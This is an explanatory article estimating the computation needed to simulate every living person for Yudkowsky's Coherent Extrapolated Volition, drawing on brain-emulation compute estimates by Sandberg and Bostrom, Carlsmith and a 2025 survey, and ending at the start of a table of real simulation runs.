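# The computing power needed to model the reflection of all living humans

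## What extrapolated volition asks a computer to do

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a very powerful artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), published the proposal in 2004. The AI would take its direction from humanity as a whole. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agree.

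The most literal way to find out what people would want after long reflection is to build a computer model of every living person, let the models learn, think and talk to one another for a long time, and then read off what they have come to want. This would take an enormous amount of computing, though exactly how much depends on what the definition of extrapolated volition requires.

### The definition, clause by clause

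*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man, Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and guesses box A, but it is in box B. His decision is box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would have picked B had he known where the diamond was. Extrapolation is the step from the decision to the volition, and it starts from knowledge about Fred, which might be a complete readout of his brain or only an approximate model of his mind.

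In the boxes example, the condition that people "knew more" takes almost no computation, because the computer changes one belief in its model of Fred and reruns one choice. But Yudkowsky also imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer and asks what he would want the code of an AI to look like. To answer, Fred would have to learn whole disciplines he has never heard of, so the computer would have to simulate the time he spends learning. Yudkowsky thinks even a crash course would take him years.

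"Thought faster" adds more thinking time, and possibly a bigger brain. Yudkowsky's example is a person who wants to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would see a simple way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. The computer has to simulate that extra week. A machine that runs a person at a thousand times life speed gets through a year of the person's experience in under nine hours, but it does the same number of operations as a machine that takes the full year. Yudkowsky also stretches the phrase to cover thinking smarter with more neurons, and simulating extra neurons does take more operations.

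The clause about being "more the people we wished we were" requires the computer to edit a mind in the direction its owner would choose and then run it again. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and gives a high-minded reason. In fact he simply hates Steve, though he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow hatred altogether. To learn what Fred would want, the computer must read his motives, project his growth over years, reduce the hatred and see whether he still endorses the killing. Yudkowsky supposes he would be horrified by it.

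The rerun may not give one answer. Yudkowsky uses "spread" to mean how much a person's extrapolated wishes vary or resist prediction, and he expects the wish to be a better person to increase spread in some people and reduce it in others. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has proposed a simpler rival to CEV, observes in *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010) that a person with inconsistent desires could grow into many different future selves, depending on what happens to them and on chaotic processes in their own head. He adds that the result may change with how one averages those selves. A computer would therefore need many runs per person.

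People must also have "grown up farther together". The extrapolation therefore has to include their dealings with one another, because Yudkowsky does not want to know what each person would decide alone in a padded cell. This clause changes the structure of the computation more than any other. Isolated minds can be simulated one after another, in any order, on whatever machine is free, but simulating a society requires keeping its members in memory at about the same point in their lives and passing messages between them.

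The AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes converge, which depends on more than how many people share a wish. A minor, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%, so the computer has to record how strongly and consistently each person wants something, as well as what they want.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a wiki entry that Yudkowsky and other editors last revised in August 2023, differs slightly from the earlier account. It sets three conditions: that people knew everything the AI knew, that they could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, and that they knew themselves perfectly and had better control over themselves. The list omits growing up together, so simulating a society would be optional. But considering "all the arguments" is a large task with no obvious end.

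Asking people what they want today would take far less computation, but it would not be CEV. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that because CEV still defines correctness by what humanity would want, somebody has to solve the whole extrapolation problem before the AI has any target.

### The ideal and its approximation

Yudkowsky meant extrapolation to use a detailed model of each person's mind, with as much detail as it takes to guess how that mind would change under the conditions of the definition. He explained this in the first of the "Previously Asked Questions" at the end of the 2004 paper, replying to a correspondent who wondered whether the idea was to treat people's present and past wishes as a data set and extend the trends. The ideal result is what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into a person's head, had the person sit and think for a year,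 and looked at their opinions after fifty years of growing up.

He then made the proposal depend much less on simulation. He thought that most of the fine detail about individuals might predictably add nothing but spread, or might never agree well enough with the rest of humanity to matter. The important step is to pose the question so that it has a factual answer, which ordinary Bayesian inference can then approximate by adjusting probabilities in light of evidence. On this reading, the year of thought and the fifty years of growing up define what the AI must predict, and it may use any method that works. Running every mind in full is the most literal method. The computing power it needs is still the natural place to start, because no other method's requirements follow from the definition.

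### Who counts

The number of minds to model depends on the base, the group whose wishes are extrapolated. The 2004 paper quickly chooses all humans now alive, and Arbital defends that choice at length. The main argument is that a narrow base can correct itself. If people would, on reflection, care about other mammals, their extrapolated wishes will protect those mammals without including them in the base. Including mammals from the start would lock in that decision even if it were a mistake, and would let in animal preferences that might turn out to be very strange. Much the same applies to intelligent aliens, some of whom might have wishes as foreign to us as a parasitic wasp's.

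The dead are a harder case, since their wishes would be recognisably human. The entry excludes them because "people who are still alive" is a simple line that everyone in the present political process can accept without haggling. The living can still include a dead person, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, if enough of them would want to. The base does include infants, uncontacted tribes and others with no say, because ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead, and because these people will have to live in the resulting future.

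A commenter beneath the entry questions whether the line is so natural. The comment lists rival schemes, such as equal weight for everyone who has ever lived or weight according to present influence, and doubts that any of them stands out enough to end the argument. Weighting people by influence would not change the number of simulations, but including past generations would multiply it, and their brains no longer exist to be scanned.

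Extrapolating only the people who build the AI would take much less computing, but the editors reject this as unfair and likely to start a fight over who controls the world. They propose instead that the AI extrapolate everyone, then extrapolate the builders alone and let them approve or refuse the result. If they refuse, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would act without any concern for others if given the power. In the worst case, the computer extrapolates the whole population twice.

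### The cost formula

Full fidelity here means simulating every living person individually, in enough detail that each simulated person reflects as the real one would. The level of detail is the smallest part of the brain the model represents, which could be a group of cells, a single neuron, a compartment of a neuron or a molecule.

"As the real one would" cannot mean making the same choice every time. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a similar issue in Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a predictor foresees what a person will choose. It imagines a predictor that measures someone's brain and body and simulates their thinking. The paper tentatively concludes that a conscious copy quite similar to the original is probably possible in principle, but that for some people the copy would have a significant chance of choosing differently. Yudkowsky accepts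 this, since he expects the extrapolation to yield a range of possibilities. So even a fully faithful simulation can at most produce the right range, with roughly the right odds.

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that brains do not do arithmetic on decimal numbers; their neurons are noisy and respond to exact timing and to their chemical surroundings. A FLOP/s figure for a brain is therefore an estimate of how fast a computer would have to work to do the brain's job.

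The cost of the literal method is then a product of four numbers:

total FLOP = people × subjective seconds per person × FLOP/s per brain × overheads

The overheads factor covers everything except running the brains once, including the simulated bodies and surroundings, the communication between minds, the repeated runs that measure spread and any second pass through the population. It equals 1 if none of these adds any computation. *Bounded Morality* (2026), a formal model of the computation that moral reasoning requires, has the same core, in which the computation needed to simulate one course of events grows with the number of time steps multiplied by the size of the representation. That model also includes the computation needed to search among possible actions. The formula above omits this because it follows what people would do, not the best thing they could do.

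A reference case for the formula assumes one subjective year per person, overheads of 1, and 1e15 FLOP/s per brain (1e15 is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros). The brain figure is based on counts of neurons and synapses and on how often they signal. A year has 365 × 24 × 3,600 seconds, or about 3.15e7, so one person's year of reflection takes 3.15e7 × 1e15 = 3.15e22 FLOP. For the world's roughly 8.3 billion people, the total is 8.3e9 × 3.15e22, or about 2.6e32 FLOP.

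Combining the results adds almost no computation. If the computer stored a million numbers about each person's wishes and did a thousand operations on each number, this step would take 8.3e18 FLOP, less than a trillionth of the total.

Because the formula is a product, a change in any one factor changes the total in the same proportion:

| Change to the reference case | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6e32 |
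| Six billion people, the figure Yudkowsky used in 2004 | 1.9e32 |
| Two passes through the population | 5.2e32 |
| Fifty subjective years each | 1.3e34 |
| 1e12 FLOP/s per brain | 2.6e29 |
| 1e18 FLOP/s per brain | 2.6e35 |

Population growth since 2004 raises the computation required by 38%, which is small compared with the effects of the other rows. The last two rows differ by a factor of a million. The least certain factor largely determines the uncertainty of the total, because the logarithm of the total is the sum of the logarithms of the factors, and independent errors in a sum combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose, for illustration, that the brain figure is uncertain by three powers of ten either way and the length of reflection by one. The total is then uncertain by √(9 + 1), or about 3.2 powers of ten, and settling the length of reflection exactly would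 reduce that only to 3. The best way to improve the estimate is therefore to narrow the least certain factor, and a more accurate population count would make almost no difference.

### Three answers to the question of cost

Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, wrote that CEV "appears to be computationally intractable", and Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes this judgment among many reasons to doubt that anyone can control advanced AI. Brundage relied on a 2005 model by Reynolds, in which the work of evaluating actions grows exponentially with the number of agents and the length of time considered. The growth is exponential when the computer must examine every combination of choices. Ten people with two options at each of ten steps can produce 2^100 different histories, about 1e30, whereas simulating only the history they would live through takes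 a hundred person-steps. The formula above assumes that the computer simulates one history, so part of the disagreement is over whether extrapolation involves searching through all of them. Brundage's other objection, that CEV sets no time horizon, applies with or without that search. Nobody has said how much further the simulated people must think before their morals count as extrapolated enough, so one factor in the formula has no upper limit.

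Goertzel was pessimistic for a more practical reason. His own variant only looks for a consistent and compact set of goals and beliefs that is well supported by evidence and close, on average, to what people already hold. It doesn't require modelling how people would mature. He said it would still take a lot of computing power. He thought it might become realistic for the whole human population in the not too distant future, but he doubted that CEV would. *When to take one box* says present technology is very far from adequate for simulating even one person making one decision.

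Others consider 2.6e32 FLOP large only by the standards of existing machines. A computer that performed 1e30 FLOP/s would finish the reference case in a little over four minutes, so on this view the computation would be trivial for a sufficiently advanced civilisation, provided that physics permits such machines and somebody builds them. Yudkowsky briefly leans this way when he writes that the extrapolation might be extremely detailed anyway, and "why not?" He was imagining that something far beyond the computers of 2004 would do the work. Arbital also treats CEV as a job for a project's second AI, after a more limited one has dealt with the immediate dangers, so the computing power would not be needed until later.

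Yudkowsky's main position is that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) does not require full simulation. He says he describes individual minds and their interactions in detail to define what he wants to approximate. The AI has to estimate the volition of a population, and he thinks a whole population may be easier to predict than one of its members. CEV also does not have to settle everything. He intends it as a starting procedure for working out what humanity would want to run next, and he guesses that people would want from it a limited set of emergency measures on which their wishes mostly agree. He also has a moral reason to avoid too much detail, since a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be a person. He suggests that for some questions, very crude models of present-day individuals, built from a tiny amount of information, might be enough. He would enjoy knowing that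 the extrapolation had taken his own choices into account, but he guesses that CEV could work without doing so.

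## Brain compute estimated from neurons, synapses and molecules

The FLOP/s per brain is the least certain number in the compute formula. Researchers estimate it by counting the brain's parts, guessing how often each part acts and how many arithmetic operations would imitate each action, and multiplying these numbers. The estimates range from about 1e12 to 1e43 FLOP/s, mostly because researchers disagree about which parts a simulation has to include.

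### Counting synapses and spikes

A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its output fibre. The fibre ends in synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another. Each spike that arrives at a synapse pushes the receiving neuron a little closer to firing or a little further from it. If a computer had to reproduce only these pushes, its workload would be

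FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike at a synapse

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, collects the biological inputs for these estimates. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, with 69 billion in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Synapse estimates range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The most precise count covers only the neocortex, the outer sheet that makes up most of the cortex, and comes to 164 trillion, give or take 17%. If that count is right, 100 trillion is too low for the whole brain.

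Recordings from the human cortex and hippocampus, mostly from patients with electrodes implanted for medical reasons, often average 0.5 to 4 spikes per second per neuron at rest. During a task, some cortical neurons average 10 to 20 or more. The formula uses the average over all neurons and the whole day, so the resting figures are probably the better guide. Even they may be too high, because electrodes miss neurons that stay quiet.

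The number of operations per spike depends on how much of the synapse the programmer models. The simplest model treats a synapse as a fixed number that the computer adds to the receiving neuron's running total, which takes one operation. A more realistic synapse has a response that rises and decays, a stock of transmitter that runs down with heavy use and then refills, and receptors whose effect depends on the receiving cell's voltage. Ten operations would cover some of this and a hundred would probably cover all of it, but these figures are judgements about programming that no experiment has established.

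| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1.6e14 | 4e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes per second | 0.5 | 1.4 | 4 |
| Operations per spike at a synapse | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| FLOP/s | 8e13 | 5.6e15 | 4e17 |

The reference case's 1e15 is towards the low end of this range. It equals the compute for a thousand trillion synapses that each receive one spike per second, with one operation per spike. The number of operations per spike is uncertain by a factor of 100, compared with 6 for the synapse count and 8 for the firing rate, so better anatomical data would narrow the range only a little.

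Older estimates were often higher because they assumed high firing rates. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists about twenty of them. Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2e16 calculations per second. In 1998, Bostrom assumed 100 signals per second and got 1e17. At one spike per second, Kurzweil's figure falls to 1e14 and Bostrom's to 1e15.

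The formula leaves out the neurons themselves, whose voltage changes between spikes. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, current flows into a neuron and leaks out, and the neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, this takes 4 to 40 operations per neuron per simulated millisecond, or 3e14 to 3e15 FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons, roughly as much as the synapses in the lower half of the table. The Hodgkin-Huxley model also simulates the ion channels that produce the spike, and takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per neuron per millisecond. At 1,200 operations, the neurons alone need 1e17 FLOP/s.

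The count also assumes that the computer does nothing at a synapse until a spike arrives. Most brain simulators instead advance the whole network in small steps, typically a tenth of a millisecond long, and update every synapse at every step. A synapse that receives one spike per second then gets 10,000 updates per second. With 1e14 synapses and ten operations per update, this clock-driven program needs 1e19 FLOP/s, whereas an event-driven program, which waits for spikes, needs 1e15 for the same biology. Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven simulation to save a few orders of magnitude in practice. The savings shrink in densely connected networks that fire a lot, and Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are hard to convert because their voltage changes continuously.

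### Eleven levels of detail

The counts so far include no detail finer than spikes. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to know how much more computing power would be needed if spikes were not enough. They studied whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the working of one particular brain closely enough to behave as that person would. They set out eleven levels of detail, adapted from a hierarchy that John Fiala presented at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, and estimated the computing power and working memory for as many of them as they could.

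| Level | What the model represents | Things to track | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI | 100 to 1,000, perhaps | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Brain areas and the links between them | 1e5 regions, 1e7 connections | No estimate | 0.00003 |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of groups of neurons | 1e8 groups, 1e13 connections | 1e15 | 50 |
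| 4. Spiking neural network | Single neurons and their spikes | 1e11 neurons, 1e15 connections | 1e18 | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages in small compartments of each neuron | 1e16 variables | 1e22 | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 1e18 variables | 1e25 | 1e6 |
| 7. Proteome | Also protein concentrations and gene expression | 1e19 variables | 1e26 | 1e7 |
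| 8. States of protein complexes | Also how proteins fit together | 1e20 variables | 1e27 | 1e8 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell the complexes are | 1e21 variables | 1e30 | 1e9 |
| 10. Single molecules | Position and motion of every molecule | 1e25 molecules | 1e43 | 3.1e14 |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | About 1e26 atoms, or fewer | No estimate | No estimate |

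Each FLOP/s figure is the number of things to track, times the operations per thing per time step, times the steps per second. At level 7 that is 1e19 × 1,000 × 10,000, or 1e26. Most of the increase from level 9 to level 10 comes from shorter time steps, since simulating moving molecules requires steps of about 1e-15 seconds.

Sandberg and Bostrom call these order-of-magnitude estimates "quite debatable", and a few of the products don't match their inputs. At level 4, 1e15 connections, ten operations and 1,000 steps per second multiply to 1e19, ten times the printed total. At level 5, they say a compartment needs 1,000 operations per millisecond but count those operations every tenth of a millisecond. Counting them every millisecond would give a total of 1e21. Their list of other people's estimates ends with a Hodgkin-Huxley calculation that gives 1.12e28 bits of storage, although its inputs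 (1e11 neurons, 1e4 compartments each, 14 bytes per compartment) multiply to 1.12e17 bits. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the larger number as the upper end of the 2008 storage range. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that reproduces the list, warns that some of the entries do not look credible. One entry gives human memory as 10^8432 bits, which Sandberg and Bostrom note is far above the physical limit on how much information matter can hold.

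The entries for the chemical levels are probably too high for another reason. The level 7 entry assumes that every protein concentration is updated 10,000 times a second, as often as the voltages, but protein concentrations mostly change over minutes and hours. Updating the 1e19 concentrations once a second would need 1e22 FLOP/s, no more than the printed figure for level 5. Sandberg and Bostrom allow for this in general terms, saying that algorithmic shortcuts might bring drastic improvements.

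Nobody knows which level of detail is enough. It depends on scale separation, in which the small parts of a system affect the large ones only through a few summary quantities. For example, the equations for how a laser beam grows and fades don't include individual atoms. Turbulent fluid lacks scale separation, so a simulation that leaves out the small eddies gets the large ones wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom think emulation is possible only if the brain has scale separation at some level above the atoms. They point out that stimulating a single neuron can influence a sensory decision, so small disturbances sometimes affect behaviour. But the brain also produces meaningful thoughts despite being full of noise. If a model's errors are smaller than that noise, it behaves in a way the real brain might have, and Yudkowsky's purposes require only a range of possible behaviour.

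### The 2007 poll

Organisers of the Oxford workshop informally polled attendees on the resolution that whole brain emulation would require. Sandberg and Bostrom name thirteen participants but do not record how many answered. The group included people who scan and model brains, as well as the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Toby Ord, and all were interested enough in brain emulation to attend. The consensus appeared to be levels 4 to 6. Two people were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought early emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9, though mature ones could mostly run at levels 4 and 5 once researchers understood the basics.

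A consensus on levels 4 to 6 puts the computing power between 1e18 and 1e25 FLOP/s, a range of a factor of ten million. A later forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute turned the poll into a probability distribution, with its mean at level 5, detailed electrophysiology, and a variance of one level. Level 4 needs one ten-thousandth of the FLOP/s of level 5, and level 6 needs 1,000 times as many as level 5.

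Some participants distinguished between what a generic human brain needs and what an individual one needs. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to a particular brain would take at least level 4, and that capturing everything that ion channels, signalling molecules, protein-level adaptation and random synaptic transmission contribute would probably take level 6 or deeper. Others put the minimum for individual properties at level 5. CEV depends on individual properties, so the upper half of the poll's range is more relevant to it than the lower half.

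### Carlsmith's four methods

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives much smaller numbers. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and consulted more than thirty experts. He was working for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted the figure for its forecasts of advanced AI.

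Carlsmith's main method counts mechanisms, as the calculation with synapses and spikes does. It estimates the compute needed to model the brain's signalling in just enough detail to reproduce its performance on tasks. He considers 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s plausible. He finds the arguments for a lower figure stronger than those for a higher one.

Another method is to find a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do and scale up from there. The classic case is the retina. Hans Moravec compared the retina's work with the instructions computers need for basic image processing and estimated 1e14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Ralph Merkle's similar comparison gave 1e12 to 1e14. Both estimates appear in the 2008 list. Carlsmith gives this method less weight than the count of mechanisms, because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and because nobody is sure what the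 visual cortex, the other obvious candidate, is doing. He treats the visual cortex comparisons as weak evidence that 1e13 to 1e17 is not much too low. Some estimates based on deep neural networks that imitate retinal neurons are higher, but he considers them even weaker evidence.

The energy method gives an upper bound on the brain's compute. The Landauer limit is the least heat a computer must give off to erase one bit at a given temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough for at most about 7e21 erasures per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain does the equivalent of at most about 7e21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the compute actually required is unlikely to exceed bounds of this kind, but he does not call the argument airtight, and some of his experts were more confident in it than others.

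In the 2008 table, a simulation at level 6 does over a thousand times more arithmetic than the brain could be doing under this ceiling, and one at level 9 does over a hundred million times more. Most of the work at those levels would go into simulating chemistry that carries no information. Programmers could leave that chemistry out, but only if they knew how to identify it.

The communication method starts from the rate at which the brain moves information between its parts, since a computer can't do arithmetic on data it hasn't received. In the 2008 list, Robert Freitas estimates this rate at 1e14 bits per second, counting one bit for each arriving spike. Fiala estimates 256,000 terabytes per second, about 20,000 times as much, because he counts the identity of every synapse and of the two neurons it joins at every update. Neither figure is in FLOP/s. AI Impacts took a similar approach,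 using a benchmark for how fast a computer can follow the links in a large network. Carlsmith discusses the method only briefly, says he has not vetted its estimates and includes it mainly to prompt further work.

Carlsmith judges that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and that there is less than a 10% chance that they require more than 1e21. He relies mostly on estimates of the compute needed to model the brain's mechanisms, which give a range centred on 1e15. Various experts were sympathetic to that range, he found the arguments for lower numbers better than those for higher ones, and the other methods did not clearly contradict it. For one specific type of brain model, his median is also about 1e15. He notes that it is easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that it is necessary, because finding one method that works with that amount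 would show that it is enough.

Carlsmith acknowledges that his training is in philosophy, that there is no consensus in neuroscience, and that he did not try to interview a representative sample of experts. He suspects that his way of finding experts favoured people sympathetic to low estimates. He also assumes that memory and data movement never limit the computer's performance, so a machine with 1e15 FLOP/s might still fail to run the software.

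### A capable brain and a particular person

CEV requires more than matching human task performance. Carlsmith would count 1e15 FLOP/s as enough if some program running on it, by any method, could do what people do. A program that wrote, planned and argued as well as a typical adult would meet his standard even if it agreed with no real person about anything.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish two kinds of successful brain emulation. A species-generic emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning. An individual emulation behaves more like one particular brain than like any other and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It can imitate the person's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one, because the diary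 holds far less information than the person's brain.

Modeling a particular person need not take more arithmetic per second than modeling a generic human brain. If memories and character lie in the pattern and strength of the synapses, simulating Anna's brain takes as much computation as simulating Ben's, because only the stored numbers differ. But Carlsmith's low figures allow for software that does the brain's job with less computation than copying its mechanisms would take, and such software may not be available for a particular person. A developer can train an efficient chess program by scoring its moves, but nobody can score a program on what Anna would believe after a year of thought. The safest course is therefore to copy her brain's mechanisms, including some that turn out not to matter.

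Long reflection makes small errors more serious too. Random errors do little harm because they only move the simulated person within the range of things they might have come to want, but a systematic error shifts the whole range. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) mentions a common variant of the COMT gene. The gene's protein breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, and the variant improves working memory. A model without this chemistry might pass most tests yet give millions of people a slightly wrong working memory throughout their simulated lives. No one knows how much that would change their considered wishes.

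### The 2025 estimates

Seventeen years after the Oxford roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirement "radically uncertain", mainly because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. They quote the roadmap's 2008 range of 1e15 to 1e30 FLOP/s, which covers its levels 3 to 9. They don't treat simulating single molecules as a practical option. Simulations of individual atoms typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, reaching a few microseconds on the best hardware, whereas the ion channel processes of interest often take milliseconds or longer. Such simulations could still help set the parameters of simpler models.

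*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds two intermediate cases of its own. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose response rises and decays. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley channels, and its synapses weaken with heavy use. The website that accompanies the survey gives an estimate of about 10 exaFLOP/s (1e19 FLOP/s) and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory for a human brain.

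The memory figure can be checked against the survey's estimate of 15 to 30 kilobytes per mouse neuron, which gives 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes for 86 billion human neurons. The survey's 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per mouse neuron would give 3e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s for a human brain, at most a thirtieth of the website's figure. The mouse brain estimates also differ, at about 0.1 petaFLOP/s in the survey and 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s on the website. Switching between event-driven and clock-driven simulation could account for a gap of that size.

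Even 1e19 is a thousand times lower than the 2008 figure for electrophysiology, although the richer case includes ion channels. Most of the difference comes from the number of compartments per neuron, which is 10,000 in Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate and five in the 2025 case. With five compartments, their 1e22 becomes 5e18. The level of simulation is therefore a poor guide to the compute needed unless the number of compartments is also specified. Linssen and Koene report that modellers can merge compartments with little change in the neuron's responses, that the error grows gradually as the number falls, and that there is no established rule for when to stop merging.

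Neither case is an upper bound, because both leave out glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond) and long-term changes in the strength of synapses. Without those long-term changes, the simulated brain cannot form new memories. That may be acceptable for a study of the visual system, but it rules out both models for CEV as they stand, because a simulated person can't reflect for a year without remembering the previous day's reasoning.

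Adding memory might take relatively little compute. A common rule strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. This takes a few extra operations per spike, which might double the compute needed for an event-driven simulation or raise it tenfold. But the rule doesn't reproduce how synapses change during rapid or bursting activity, and more accurate models also track the calcium that flows into the synapse. In real brains, Linssen and Koene note, lasting memory also depends on making new proteins, switching genes on and off, and growing and removing synapses. The simulation can stay at level 4 or 5 if a compact rule can replace all these processes, but otherwise it has to include some of level 7. Whether a year of reflection takes 1e16 or 1e22 FLOP/s depends largely on this.

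### Testing which detail matters

Linssen and Koene, who work at the Carboncopies Foundation, a charity that promotes brain emulation, point out that every extra mechanism, compartment or decimal place in a model may improve accuracy but always adds computation. Halving the time step typically doubles it. Some models store each number in 64 bits and others in 8 or fewer, and the savings add up across so many synapses. Nobody can tell in advance whether a given amount of extra computing would improve a model more through finer compartments or greater numerical precision, because the choices interact and small effects can accumulate.

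Linssen and Koene propose two kinds of test to settle such questions. One would compare the simulated network's activity with biological activity, and the other would examine the emulated person on a comprehensive set of skills. Fidelity would then measure how closely the model's behaviour matches that of the original individual, or of a standard brain of the same type, and engineers could look for the highest fidelity within a fixed budget. They concede that a single overall score would be difficult to define. They also expect people to choose different trade-offs, and worry that only the rich could afford the best emulations. CEV has a similar problem, because if a computer modelled some people in more detail than others, it would predict those people's wishes more accurately.

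Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested a way to run such tests without a living subject. Researchers would build a simulation at the finest feasible resolution, then coarsen it step by step to find the point at which its large-scale behaviour changes. In a related project, Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge*, competitors try to reconstruct synthetic neural circuits whose true wiring and function the organisers know. The scoring covers structure, dynamics and behaviour. Mistakes in the reconstructions are easy to detect, but passing the test is only evidence about details that the designers thought to include.

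Real animals avoid that limitation. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, a post announcing the survey, recommends organisms with fewer than a million neurons, in which whole-brain recording is already feasible and researchers can test which biological details an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues describe ZAPBench, one of the field's most advanced benchmarks, in which models use 10 seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish to predict the next 30 seconds. A subjective year is about a million times longer than that 30-second prediction, and a fish is a poor guide to how humans revise their values.

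The end result of CEV is the hardest part to test. The tests compare a model with an original, but the person who has reflected for a year, or grown up for fifty more, does not exist yet. Researchers could emulate a volunteer, wait a year and compare the two, but their experiences would differ from the first minute. Researchers could only check whether the emulation had changed in the ways that real people change, with about the same variety.

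### The cost for everyone, level by level

In the reference case, one subjective year for each person adds up to 2.6e17 seconds of simulated life. Multiplying this by the FLOP/s per brain gives the total FLOP needed at each level. The table uses the 2008 figures as printed and adds a row for the 2025 estimate. The running times are for a hypothetical computer that performs 1e30 FLOP/s.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s per brain | FLOP for everyone | Time at 1e30 FLOP/s | Memory to hold everyone at once (bytes) |
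|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Populations of neurons | 1e15 | 2.6e32 | 4 minutes | 4e23 |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 1e18 | 2.6e35 | 3 days | 7e25 |
| 2025 estimate for human scale | 1e19 | 2.6e36 | 30 days | 0.8e25 to 2.5e25 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 1e22 | 2.6e39 | 83 years | 8e25 |
| 6. Metabolites | 1e25 | 2.6e42 | 83,000 years | 8e27 |
| 7. Proteins | 1e26 | 2.6e43 | 830,000 years | 8e28 |
| 8. Protein complexes | 1e27 | 2.6e44 | 8.3 million years | 8e29 |
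| 9. Location of complexes | 1e30 | 2.6e47 | 8.3 billion years | 8e30 |
| 10. Single molecules | 1e43 | 2.6e60 | 8e22 years | 3e36 |

Level 3 and the reference case have the same FLOP/s by coincidence, but they assume different models. A level 3 model tracks only the average activity of groups of neurons, which most of the workshop participants thought was too coarse. The reference case models individual spiking neurons, as at level 4, but with event-driven synapses that need almost no computation between spikes. The level 4 row or the 2025 row is more suitable for readers who doubt that such a program would work at the scale of a brain.

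Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s per brain comes to between 2.6e30 and 2.6e34 FLOP for everyone over the year, and the 1e21 FLOP/s he considers unlikely comes to 2.6e38. The workshop's levels 4 to 6 span 2.6e35 to 2.6e42 FLOP. The two ranges do not overlap, mostly because the estimates address different questions and because of clock-driven updating. A simulation that preserved individuals and formed memories, but took every safe shortcut, might plausibly need between 1e16 and 1e22 FLOP/s per brain, or 2.6e33 to 2.6e39 FLOP in total.

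The memory requirement varies much less than the FLOP/s among the levels that the workshop favoured. Between levels 4 and 5, the FLOP/s rise 10,000-fold but the memory rises by only a quarter, because both models store the state of about 1e15 synapses or compartments. Because Yudkowsky's people grow up together, the computer would have to keep all 8.3 billion minds in working memory, or load a person's mind from storage whenever somebody wanted to talk to them.

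## What real brain simulations and brain scans have cost

Timed runs of large brain simulations provide a check on estimates that come from counting the brain's parts. Researchers usually report speed as a slowdown, the number of seconds a computer needs to simulate one second of brain activity. At a slowdown of 65, a simulated person would take 65 calendar years to experience one year. Multiplying the slowdown by the computer's speed in FLOP/s gives the FLOP per simulated second, which is the FLOP/s per brain in the cost formula.

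### The largest runs

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
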